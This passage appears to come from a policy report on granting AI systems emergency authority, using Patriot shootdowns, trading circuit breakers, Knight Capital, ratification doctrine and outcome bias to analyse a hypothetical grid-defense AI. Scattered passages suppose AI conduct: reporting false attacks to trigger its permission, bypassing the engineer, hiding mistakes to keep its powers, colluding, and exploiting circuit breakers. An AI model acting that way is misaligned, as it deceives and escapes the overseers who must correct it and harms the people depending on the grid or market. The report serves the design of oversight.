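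Permission can also outlast the situation it was meant for. Papers from October 1968 show that the instructions then in force called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked and even if the attack was conventional. By then the two countries were bitter rivals. Lyndon Johnson's advisers proposed narrowing the instructions.

Eisenhower's commanders had permission to launch, but they could still decide to wait if a report looked doubtful. An automated weapon would wait only if its designers had built it to do so.

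### The Patriot shootdowns

On April 2, 2003, the month after a Patriot crew destroyed the British Tornado, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready, apparently to prepare for a decision on whether to fire. The battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

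The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published its findings in January 2005. Patriot had done its main job well. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

The board also found three weaknesses. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft worked badly, and nobody had fixed it even though exercises had already shown the problem. Patriot batteries had poor links to the rest of the air defense network, so crews often could not check what others saw. And how Patriot operated did not suit the war. It was largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust it, which made sense against heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq there were only nine missile attacks, and about 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft.

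As a rough illustration, suppose a system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In a war with 41,000 friendly flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. In a war with 4,000 friendly flights and 900 missiles, it would probably raise at most one false alarm. Officials who judged the system by the second war would give it a permission much too broad for the first.

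The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which counts against Santoro, who would move people away from individual decisions. But he could fairly answer that most of the failures came earlier, when designers wrote criteria that were too broad and officials deployed an identification system they had seen fail in exercises. Both accounts fit the evidence. People had authorized Patriot for one kind of war and used it in another, and the crews had little chance to notice the difference in time.

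The directive exempts weapons of this type from senior review, since Patriot defends bases against fast attacks under an operator's supervision. The best-known friendly-fire deaths from an automated weapon therefore involved a class that needs no such review. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked how the updated directive would prevent similar accidents. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to study the risks, and feared that a foreign enemy might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing such an accident.

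### What permission for a general-purpose AI would need

Phalanx can only aim, fire or hold fire, so its designers could study each action beforehand. A general-purpose AI that runs a power grid's defenses could write software, reset equipment or send instructions to staff, and combine these steps in ways nobody had listed. If the board told it to do whatever would stop an attack, the board would be authorizing a goal without knowing which actions it had allowed.

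The board could narrow the permission by limiting what the AI is able to do. Engineers could build the controls so that the AI can do nothing except cut off one region at a time, for at most four hours. Its reasoning could be as complicated as the attack required, but it could take only actions from a list that people had already studied. For example, they could find out in spring which hospitals lack backup generators and take those hospitals' regions off the list. The disadvantage is that some attacks will call for a step that isn't on the list, and the engineer will then have to decide in 90 seconds from a one-page summary.

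Limits in time and space are harder to set for software than for a gun. A Phalanx round has a limited range, but cutting off one region of a power grid may shift power flows onto lines elsewhere, and two disconnections that are each safe could together bring down the rest of the grid. The board would need to limit the combined effect of disconnections as well as the effect of each one.

It would also need to know the conditions in which the AI will act. A ship's crew can practice against drones that fly like missiles, but nobody can stage an attack that exploits a flaw no engineer has discovered. Good test results may not carry over to unfamiliar conditions. The directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, mission or expected opponents change substantially. Developers update general-purpose models often, so officials would have to keep repeating the review or rely on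 a review of an older version. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy in this field may be out of date six months after officials write it.

Someone also has to decide whether the conditions for using the permission have been met. The Phalanx operator counts incoming threats, and Eisenhower's commanders had to judge whether they could still reach the President. Under the grid company's plan, the AI itself would report that it had detected an attack of the specified kind. A misaligned AI could then use the permission at any time by reporting a false attack, and an intruder could trigger its use by feeding the AI false data. The board could guard against this by requiring a second signal that the AI cannot influence, such as readings from separate meters at the substations. The second signal helps only if it rests on different evidence from the AI's report, as the Patriot crew learned.

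The U.S. Department of Defense's rules exclude cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so they would not apply to the grid AI even if the military ran it. Battlefield software also raises questions of definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the software that chooses targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, officials might review each drone carefully but never review the AI that directs them all.

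A permission for such a system should also expire. The White House memorandum requires the Pentagon to review its directive every year, and the grid company's board could go further by letting its permission lapse each spring unless the members vote to renew it.

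## The case for automatic stops: what trading shows

A grid company that authorizes its AI in advance has to work out which actions are acceptable. Stock exchanges instead let trading programs buy or sell for any reason, and nobody has to follow that reason before the trade goes through. Automatic rules as fast as the programs limit the damage from bad trades. Supporters of automatic stops would likewise let an AI act on reasons nobody has followed, as long as a simple, understandable rule halts it before the harm passes a limit people have chosen.

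Such a rule doesn't require anyone to diagnose the problem. In the grid case, stopping the AI after it had cut off a certain amount of power would limit the damage, whatever the cause.

### How US stock markets limit the damage

Suppose a faulty program at an investment firm starts selling a large company's shares at any price. Its orders go through a broker's computers before they reach an exchange. Under Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, the broker must have controls that block obviously mistaken orders, such as duplicates, and orders that would exceed preset limits on credit or capital. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a ruling against the broker Knight Capital.

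If the orders get through, price bands limit how far they can move the share price. The SEC approved this system, *limit up-limit down*, in May 2012. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* traces it to simpler pauses for single stocks, which began as a trial in June 2010. Computers continually calculate the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and nobody may trade too far above or below it. The limit is 5% for most large companies and wider for smaller and cheaper stocks. If such a large company's average is $100, the lowest permitted price is $95. If the best offer to sell falls to $95 and buyers do not take all the shares offered at that price within 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. It restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and matches them at a single price.

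The market-wide circuit breakers depend on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes. If the fall reaches 13%, trading stops for another 15 minutes. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

Exchanges can also cancel trades afterward if the price was "clearly erroneous", meaning far from what the stock was selling for at the time. As with ratification, someone decides later whether an action stands, but canceling a trade can undo most of its effects.

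### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

US markets had only some of these protections on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. That September, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report at length.

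At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how little time it took. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

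At that moment an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, the contract reopened at about 1,056 points and reached 1,097 within three minutes. By 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had started.

Nobody could have worked out in five seconds why the price was falling. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. The pause probably helped by interrupting the selling long enough for buyers, including those using computers, to place new orders. A single recovery can't prove this, since the E-mini was already so cheap that prices might have turned anyway. But Kirilenko and colleagues consider short pauses with an orderly restart a good remedy. They found that high-speed traders made the crash worse by rushing to trade ahead of slower ones,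 though they did not cause it.

The pause did not cover individual stocks, and many kept falling. Many trading firms had set their own systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Each stop was sensible for the firm that made it, but together they removed many of the buyers when they were needed. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, including some at a penny a share.

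The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger because they then required the Dow Jones Industrial Average to fall at least 10%, and it was down about 9% at its lowest. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and based them on the broader S&P 500.

That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel the trades that were at least 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at 59% below it did not get the shares back. The exchanges chose this cutoff after the event, and many traders complained to the regulators' staff that they could not tell beforehand which trades would stand. This uncertainty can deepen a crash by discouraging buyers, because someone who buys at a very low price and resells the shares could lose heavily if the exchange cancels only the purchase.

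### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. In late July 2012 its technicians installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but one technician missed the eighth. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that program on. The old program originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares and didn't test whether the program would still stop.

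When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight took 45 minutes to stop it and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the old program, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

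Knight's technicians then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program on those servers too. They would have done better to disconnect the servers first and look for the cause later. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

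The exchanges' protections did not make up for Knight's inadequate ones. Of the affected stocks, 37 moved more than 10%, and Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Its unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion would largely offset each other in any index of the whole market, so a circuit breaker tied to the S&P 500 could hardly have detected the error. The exchanges canceled trades in only six stocks, because after 2010 they had set narrower rules in advance for which trades counted as erroneous. Only a limit at Knight could have worked well, since only Knight could compare the orders it sent with those its customers had placed.

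Rule 15c3-5 had already been in force for a year. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the order system failed. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

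### Whether halts calm markets

The effect of trading halts is hard to measure because halts happen only on bad days, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without them. The best-known recent cases in the United States are from the start of the Covid pandemic. The S&P 500 fell 7% on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, which triggered a 15-minute halt in all stock trading each time. On the first three days the index closed lower still, down as much as 12% on March 16. On March 18 it recovered slightly and closed down about 5%. It did not reach the 13% threshold for a second halt on any of the four days.

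A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied these halts and reported in 2021 that the halts had apparently calmed the market without doing harm. The group's members had helped design and run the system they were judging, and they had no similar days without halts for comparison. Still, trading resumed in an orderly way on all four days, which is some evidence that a clear rule known to everyone can pause a huge market safely.

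Pauses in single stocks worked much less well on August 24, 2015. Prices fell sharply at the opening, and the price bands triggered 1,278 halts that day. Just 327 exchange-traded products accounted for 1,058 of them, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of stocks and trade like a single stock. These figures come from an SEC analysis reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

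One explanation is that trading in many of the underlying stocks had not started or had stopped, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth and were unwilling to buy them. If so, halts in some securities caused halts in others. This explanation is incomplete, because the price of a large fund tracking Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly, though all of those stocks had opened on time. And 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. One financial adviser had placed orders to sell if a price fell by 15%, but the sales went through at losses of around 30%. Exchanges later changed how stocks reopen after a pause.

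China had the worst experience with automatic stops. On January 4, 2016, it introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds that day. On January 7 it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and after the pause it reached 7% in only about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed traders' search for the right price and increased volatility.

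Many economists blame the *magnet effect*, in which investors who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts and so trigger it. In China the thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell at once. The US thresholds are six or seven percentage points apart. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a few stocks that hit their individual price ceilings during the market's collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold when the market index was 3% from the circuit breaker's threshold. The sample is small, but it suggests one stop can strengthen the pull of another.

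*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the effect. According to MIT Sloan, where some of the researchers work, it compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors in the model disagree about how well shares will do, and the optimists borrow to buy more. They could not sell during a halt if bad news arrived, so they cut their borrowing when one looks likely. To do this, they must sell shares to more pessimistic investors, who pay less. As the market approaches the threshold, prices therefore swing more widely and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. The real market data the researchers analyzed fit these predictions.

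In the model, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. It does harm when people mainly trade to share risks, because it stops them from passing on a risk they can no longer bear. It can help when they mainly trade on mistaken beliefs, because it prevents some bad trades. A regulator would need to know why people are trading to tell which case applies, and could not learn that from the price.

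Regulators can reduce the magnet effect by changing what triggers a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that the effect is weaker if the halt depends on how wildly the price is moving rather than how far it has fallen. Investors then have no fixed price to race toward. Exchanges would still have to test this in real markets.

### What regulators expect from AI traders

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and then act to make it more likely. Such a model could exploit a circuit breaker. If it learned that other traders rush to sell when the price nears the breaker's threshold, it could bet on a fall and then push the price toward that threshold.

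A year later the Bank was simulating "herding", in which many AI agents make the same trades at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Price-based halts handle this danger best, because a crowd of sellers moves the price whatever its reasons. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned in November 2026 that AI agents might also collude. Collusion is harder to catch with a price limit, because agents can cheat other investors a little on each trade without causing a sudden price move.

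The Bank has also begun to question human approval. In June 2026 deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). In the same speech, quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, she raised as a question for study whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. By late September, however, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for a kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

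A kill switch that shut off only the faulty AI would need more information than a circuit breaker does, because someone would have to identify which of many agents was causing the trouble. Knight's staff could not do that quickly even inside their own firm. Stopping the whole market removes the need to identify the agent, but it also stops investors who have done nothing wrong from trading.

### What a power grid, a cyber defense or a war lacks

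Trading halts work as well as they do because stock markets meet four conditions: everyone can measure the price, a pause is fairly safe, money can repair the losses, and an authority can stop everyone at once. Outside finance, some or all of these conditions are missing.

A power grid comes closest to a market in how easily trouble can be measured. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls across the whole network, and automatic equipment cuts off some customers if it falls too far. This equipment is a circuit breaker in this report's sense. But frequency does not reveal every kind of trouble. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, generators disconnected to avoid damage from high voltage, and each disconnection made the problem worse for the rest. As with the trading firms in 2010, each plant's stop was sensible on its own, but together the stops made the collapse worse. The emergency plans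 for cutting off customers ran but could not prevent the blackout.

Cyber defense and war have no equivalent of a market price. The people in charge can count blocked connections or missile strikes, but the count does not show whether the targets were right. For example, a limit of ten strikes an hour would not stop an AI from choosing a school as its first target.

Pausing is also more dangerous outside markets. An investor who cannot sell for 15 minutes may lose money, but the companies whose shares have stopped trading carry on as usual. A power grid has to balance supply and demand every second, so stopping all of it means a blackout. In a cyberattack or a war, a rule can halt the defender's AI but not the attacker, so the side that pauses may lose.

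Money also cannot repair every loss. Most of the money Knight lost went to other traders, and investors rescued the firm. Exchanges can cancel a trade and return the shares, but nobody can bring back a patient who died when the power went out, or the crew of the British Tornado.

The SEC and the exchanges can stop all US stock trading with one rule. A national grid operator has similar power within its own country, but its network may depend on neighboring networks it does not control. A cyberattack can pass through computers owned by hundreds of companies in different countries. In a war, no authority has power over both sides, so a halt that binds both requires them to agree to it.

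The grid company could still copy the broker's limits, which apply to one firm's actions rather than the whole market. Its engineers could cap how much power the AI may cut off in an hour and build the cap into the equipment that controls the switches, so that neither the AI nor an intruder controlling it could change the cap. The Knight case is a reason to make the cap automatic rather than rely on someone watching a screen.

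However, an attacker who knew about the cap could feed the AI false signs of an attack in quiet regions until it used up the hour's allowance, then strike elsewhere. The automatic stop would hold the AI back just as the real attack began, and the engineer would again have 90 seconds to decide whether to override it.

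## The case for acting first and ratifying afterwards

A permission or a cap covers only the emergencies people foresaw when they set it. If the attack on the grid calls for a step nobody authorized, the engineer can keep to the rules and perhaps lose the grid, or break them and explain later. A long tradition in politics and law allows the second choice, as long as whoever acts then submits to the judgment of those they acted for. People then have weeks, rather than 90 seconds, to examine the reasons.

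### Breaking the rule and owning up

The legal scholar Oren Gross, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), traces the idea to John Locke, the 17th-century English philosopher. Locke argued that lawmakers cannot foresee everything and are often too slow, so rulers need *prerogative*, a power to act for the public good "without the prescription of the Law, and sometimes even against it." He thought the people tacitly accept this power while a ruler uses it for their benefit. If a ruler abuses it, the people have no judge to turn to and can only revolt.

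Thomas Jefferson wanted explicit approval for actions an official had taken without authority. In 1807, a British warship attacked an American one while Congress was away. Jefferson bought munitions with money Congress had not authorized, and later asked it to approve the spending. He had earlier compared an official in this position to a guardian who makes a good bargain for a child without the authority to do so. Once the child grows up, the guardian must explain the bargain and admit, "you may disavow me."

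Abraham Lincoln went much further when the Civil War began in April 1861. Congress was not due to meet until December. Lincoln summoned it for July 4, but before it met he called out the militia, blockaded Southern ports, moved public money to defense and, in some places, suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln said he had taken these steps "whether strictly legal or not", trusting Congress to ratify them. On August 6 Congress approved those that concerned the armed forces and the militia.

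The owners of ships the Navy had seized under the blockade took their case to the Supreme Court. In the Prize Cases of 1863, the Court ruled five to four that Lincoln had the right to impose the blockade. The majority added that if he had needed permission from Congress, its later vote had supplied it. The dissenters thought no later vote could make the earlier seizures valid.

Gross built his general theory, the *extra-legal measures* model, on this history. He believes governments in grave danger will break the rules, whatever they are. If judges and lawmakers stretch the law to permit this, the change remains after the danger has passed. He would keep the rule as it is and have officials break it openly. His example is a suspect who knows where a bomb is hidden. Gross would keep an absolute ban on torture, and an interrogator who broke it would have to admit it publicly. The public could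 then respond with prosecution, lawsuits or dismissal, or excuse the interrogator through a pardon, an acquittal or a law that covers the damages.

In this model, an act can be the right thing to do in the circumstances and still be a wrong that someone must answer for. Gross illustrates this with George Little, a Navy captain who seized a Danish ship sailing from a French port during hostilities with France. President John Adams had ordered the Navy to seize ships going to or from French ports, but Congress had authorized it to seize only ships going to them. In 1804 the Supreme Court made Little pay damages, although he had followed the President's order. Congress repaid him in 1807, but the seizure remained illegal.

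Little could not have counted on that repayment. Andrew Jackson was fined $1,000 after he jailed a judge in New Orleans in 1815, and he waited 29 years for Congress to refund him. Gross considers this uncertainty a safeguard, because officials who may face ruin will break the law only when they think the stakes are high enough.

### Approval under fear, and exceptions that last

People who have just been through an emergency are often still afraid and tend to support whoever protected them, especially if the harm fell on a minority. In February 1942 Franklin Roosevelt signed the order that led to the removal of more than 100,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. About a month later, Congress made it a crime to disobey the military's instructions under that order, and it did not apologize until 1988.

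Gross expects citizens who value their constitution to be wary of officials who break it, and wants them to judge after the crisis. He concedes that nothing in his model prevents the public from approving something terrible, but thinks no other model would save a people who had stopped caring about liberty. This defense is weaker for the grid company, because its board members chose the AI and so have their own reasons to find that it acted well.

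Critics also fear that exceptions will become normal. Officials who get away with breaking the law once may do it again, and citizens may respect the law less. Gross replies that an official who admits to breaking a rule confirms that the rule exists, while a court that stretches the rule creates a precedent.

The record since Lincoln counts against Gross's model. By his own account, later presidents have claimed that the Constitution already gives them emergency powers, which lets them avoid the public admission of overreach that his model requires. Even Jefferson admitted only in a private letter that he had exceeded his powers when he bought Louisiana. Officials also face less personal risk now. People can sue federal officials for violating their constitutional rights, but the government almost always pays.

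### What counts as ratification

People often exceed their authority when they act for others, so courts have had to work out exactly when later approval counts. These cases fall under the law of agency, in which the person who acts is the *agent* and the person acted for is the *principal*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the American rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, where sections 4.01 to 4.08 deal with ratification. *Ratification*, by Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of that Restatement, explains the doctrine. A principal who ratifies an act becomes bound by it as if the agent had had authority all along.

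To ratify, the principal must know the material facts or knowingly go ahead without them. A 1927 Iowa case, *Miller v. Chatsworth Savings Bank*, describes the second option as a willingness to risk that one's information is incomplete. These rules do not directly govern the grid AI, because they require an agent to be a person and the law does not regard software as a person. They still help explain what the board would be doing if it approved an unauthorized disconnection.

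A board vote to approve "whatever the AI did that night" would not ratify the disconnection, because, as DeMott notes, open-ended consent is ineffective. Merely benefiting from the disconnection would not ratify it either. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), the Arkansas Supreme Court held that a man had not ratified his agent's unauthorized purchase by profiting from it, because he had already sold the property when he learned the facts. The grid company would be in a similar position, because it could not give back the protection it had received.

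Silence is riskier. According to DeMott, a principal who knows the facts and does not object may appear to consent, and an agent whose principal has accepted similar acts without objecting may reasonably believe it has authority for the next one. If the board said nothing after the first unauthorized disconnection and left the AI in control of the switches, it would come close to authorizing the second, and exceptions could become normal without anyone voting for them.

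DeMott also compares the power to ratify to a financial option, because the principal can wait to see how things turn out before deciding. The law limits how long the principal can wait, to protect the other parties. Without a deadline, the board could wait for the press coverage and ratify the disconnection only if newspapers called it a rescue rather than a disaster.

A principal who ratifies an agent's act usually gives up any claim against the agent, but DeMott reports that French and Belgian law let the principal expressly keep such claims. Similarly, the board could take responsibility toward the hospitals and still seek damages from the AI's developer.

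### Approving what one still cannot follow

Suppose weeks have passed and the company's experts still cannot reconstruct why the AI cut off the region. The board knows the region was cut off, who was harmed, and that nobody can explain the decision. It may not know whether there was an attack, which is surely a material fact. Under agency law, the board could still ratify the AI's action, but only by knowingly taking the risk of being wrong.

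That would settle who answers for the blackout, so patients' families would know whom to sue and shareholders would know whom to dismiss. But it would leave open whether the blackout was justified, and Gross's model depends on somebody being able to judge that. The public is supposed to punish officials who broke the law needlessly and forgive those who had to. If the public cannot tell them apart, officials have less reason to break the law only when they must.

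A board that cannot follow the reasons for the AI's action can adopt the action as its own, but it cannot honestly declare it justified. It could say so, compensate the people harmed and take away the AI's control of the switches until someone can explain what happened. It could also leave room to change its mind, as section 2314 of California's Civil Code does by letting people rescind a ratification they made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts.

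### What a good outcome proves

Suppose the company had allowed the AI only to recommend disconnections, but the AI cut off the region without waiting for the engineer, and the rest of the grid stayed up. The board's judgment should depend on what investigators find.

They may work out the reasons within three weeks and show that malicious code was about to spread beyond the region. The board can then follow and judge the justification, but it still has to ask what the AI knew during the 90 seconds. If the decisive proof came from a computer that police seized later, the AI may only have guessed right. Even if the AI had good reason to cut off the region, it may not have had good reason to bypass the engineer, who might have said yes.

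The investigators may instead find only that the rest of the grid survived. It would also have survived a false alarm, so its survival is not evidence that the AI was right. An AI that raised only false alarms would appear to have a perfect record of saving the grid. Suppose the board thinks the chance of a real attack was 50%, and that cutting off a region stops a real attack four times out of five. Out of 100 such cases, the rest of the grid would survive 40 of the 50 real attacks and all 50 false alarms. Once the board learns that the grid survived, it should therefore lower its estimate of a real attack from 50% to about 44%.

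The investigators may instead discover that the attack was real but that a mistake in the attackers' code would have stopped it from spreading further. In that case, the region lost power for nothing, and the AI deserves no credit for the grid's survival. Its decision may still have been reasonable if it had no way to detect the mistake in time. The board would never have learned any of this from the outcome alone, because nobody could observe what would have happened if the region had stayed connected.

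People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had 20 students read about a physician who chose a heart operation for a patient. The operation would relieve the man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of those who had it. The students rated the quality of the decision from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their own ratings still showed the bias.

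Another of the experiments resembles the case of the attack that would have stopped by itself. A man takes a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 on average when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 when they learned that it would have won, although he received $200 either way. A board might likewise condemn a reasonable disconnection because it later proved unnecessary.

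*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery experiment with a much larger sample of 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, and found the same bias. People who were told the surgery succeeded rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than people who were told it failed, which is a large gap for a psychology experiment. The gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among those who said that outcomes should not count.

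These participants rated short stories and had nothing to investigate, so a board with weeks and a staff of experts may do better. Baron and Hershey also point out that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew things the judge does not, as is true for the grid board. But this outcome fits a false alarm at least as well as a rescue. The company could ask outside engineers to judge the AI's decision from the records available at the time, without telling them the outcome. That would reduce the bias, but it would not help if the engineers could not follow the records either.

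### An actor with nothing to fear

Gross relies on officials fearing what the public will do to them. An AI may have no such fear, and, as Robert Sparrow argued about autonomous weapons, nobody can meaningfully punish a machine, so something else would have to restrain it.

Lawmakers could make developers liable for the harm their AI systems wrongly cause. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), employers are liable for the wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to train their systems to stay within their permissions. But developers would respond to the threat of liability months before an emergency, and with all their customers in mind. They might also train their systems to be too passive, because an AI that causes a needless blackout is easier to blame than one that recommends the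 right step and waits. And liability would deter a well-insured developer less, much as it deters officials less when the government pays their damages.

The company could also withdraw the AI's powers. The American Law Institute's rules let a principal revoke an agent's authority at any time, and an engineer can do this to an AI by disconnecting it from the controls. This prevents a repeat even if the AI doesn't care about losing its powers. The threat of withdrawal deters only an AI that wants to keep its powers, and such an AI would also have a reason to hide its mistakes from investigators. After a withdrawal, the company would face the next attack without its fastest defense, and other grid companies might still be running the same model.

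If neither measure influences the AI, its restraint has to come entirely from its training and from controls it cannot bypass. Ratification would then restrain only the people who built, bought and installed it. Gross's argument is therefore a much stronger defence of rule-breaking by an engineer than by an AI. An engineer who overrides a safety cap, records why and waits for the inquiry takes the kind of risk Captain Little took. A company that wants to keep this safeguard has to leave the rule-breaking to a person.

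## The case for trusting a proven record

A board that cannot follow the AI's reasons for a disconnection may still be able to judge the AI by its record over hundreds of disconnections. Suppose many grid companies had used the same AI for ten years, and investigators had later confirmed that nearly all the attacks it reported were real. Most people would then let the engineer act on its reports. On this view, reliability can justify accepting an action even if nobody has followed the reasons for it. The record would have to count confirmed attacks rather than how often the grid survived, because a grid also survives when the alarm is false.

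### Why reliability might be enough

Most of what anyone knows depends on other people's reasons. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that he can rationally believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, if he has good reason to think an expert has it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, objects to the claim that such a believer has no evidence at all. Scientists rely on one another too, so if an expert's word is not evidence, many experts lack evidence themselves. Hardwig's chains of trust end with people who have seen the evidence, but if nobody has followed the grid AI's analysis, experts can vouch only for its past results.

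In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends and revises his earlier account of when people should obey an authority instead of deciding for themselves. On his account, an authority is legitimate if people who follow it act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than they would by following their own judgment. Its instruction then replaces their own weighing of those reasons. Raz was writing about people and governments, but the engineer could apply the same test to an AI. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticizes a further condition, that people must be able to know that the authority is legitimate. An engineer with 90 seconds and no record to consult could not know this about the AI.

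London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, proposes judging diagnostic software as doctors judge drugs, by the evidence that it helps patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand lithium, but they rightly use both because they have evidence that the drugs help. Critics reply that accuracy alone does not help a patient. A doctor has to interpret the software's answer and act on it, and may do this better with a less accurate system that is easier to understand.

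Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply a similar idea to computer simulations that run through too many steps for anyone to check. Under their view, *computational reliabilism*, people may trust the results if the process that produces them is reliable. They name four sources of evidence of reliability: tests of the program and its fit with the world, checks that the results hold up when assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. The difficulty is deciding which cases to count. The grid AI might be right about 99% of all attacks but only half of those that use an unknown method, and the engineer would not know which figure applied tonight.

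### How TCAS tells pilots what to do

Airline pilots already follow a machine's instructions without being given reasons. The machine, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is a last defense for when air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. A collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956 started the search for such a device, according to an FAA booklet on the system. US law later required larger passenger aircraft to carry TCAS by the end of 1993.

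TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance and height. It divides the distance by the speed at which the aircraft are approaching each other to estimate the time until they meet. For example, two aircraft seven nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 35 seconds. At normal cruising heights, a recorded voice says "traffic, traffic" when about 48 seconds remain, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. With about 35 seconds left, TCAS gives an instruction to maneuver. Closer to the ground the instruction comes later, in some cases when 15 seconds remain, because earlier warnings there would include too many false alarms.

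TCAS chooses a maneuver by projecting two paths for its own aircraft, one climbing and one descending. It usually picks the path that passes farther from the other aircraft, though it avoids crossing the other's altitude if it can get enough distance without doing so. It then looks for the gentlest maneuver that provides enough distance. If both aircraft have TCAS, their systems exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb, climb" and the other hears "descend, descend".

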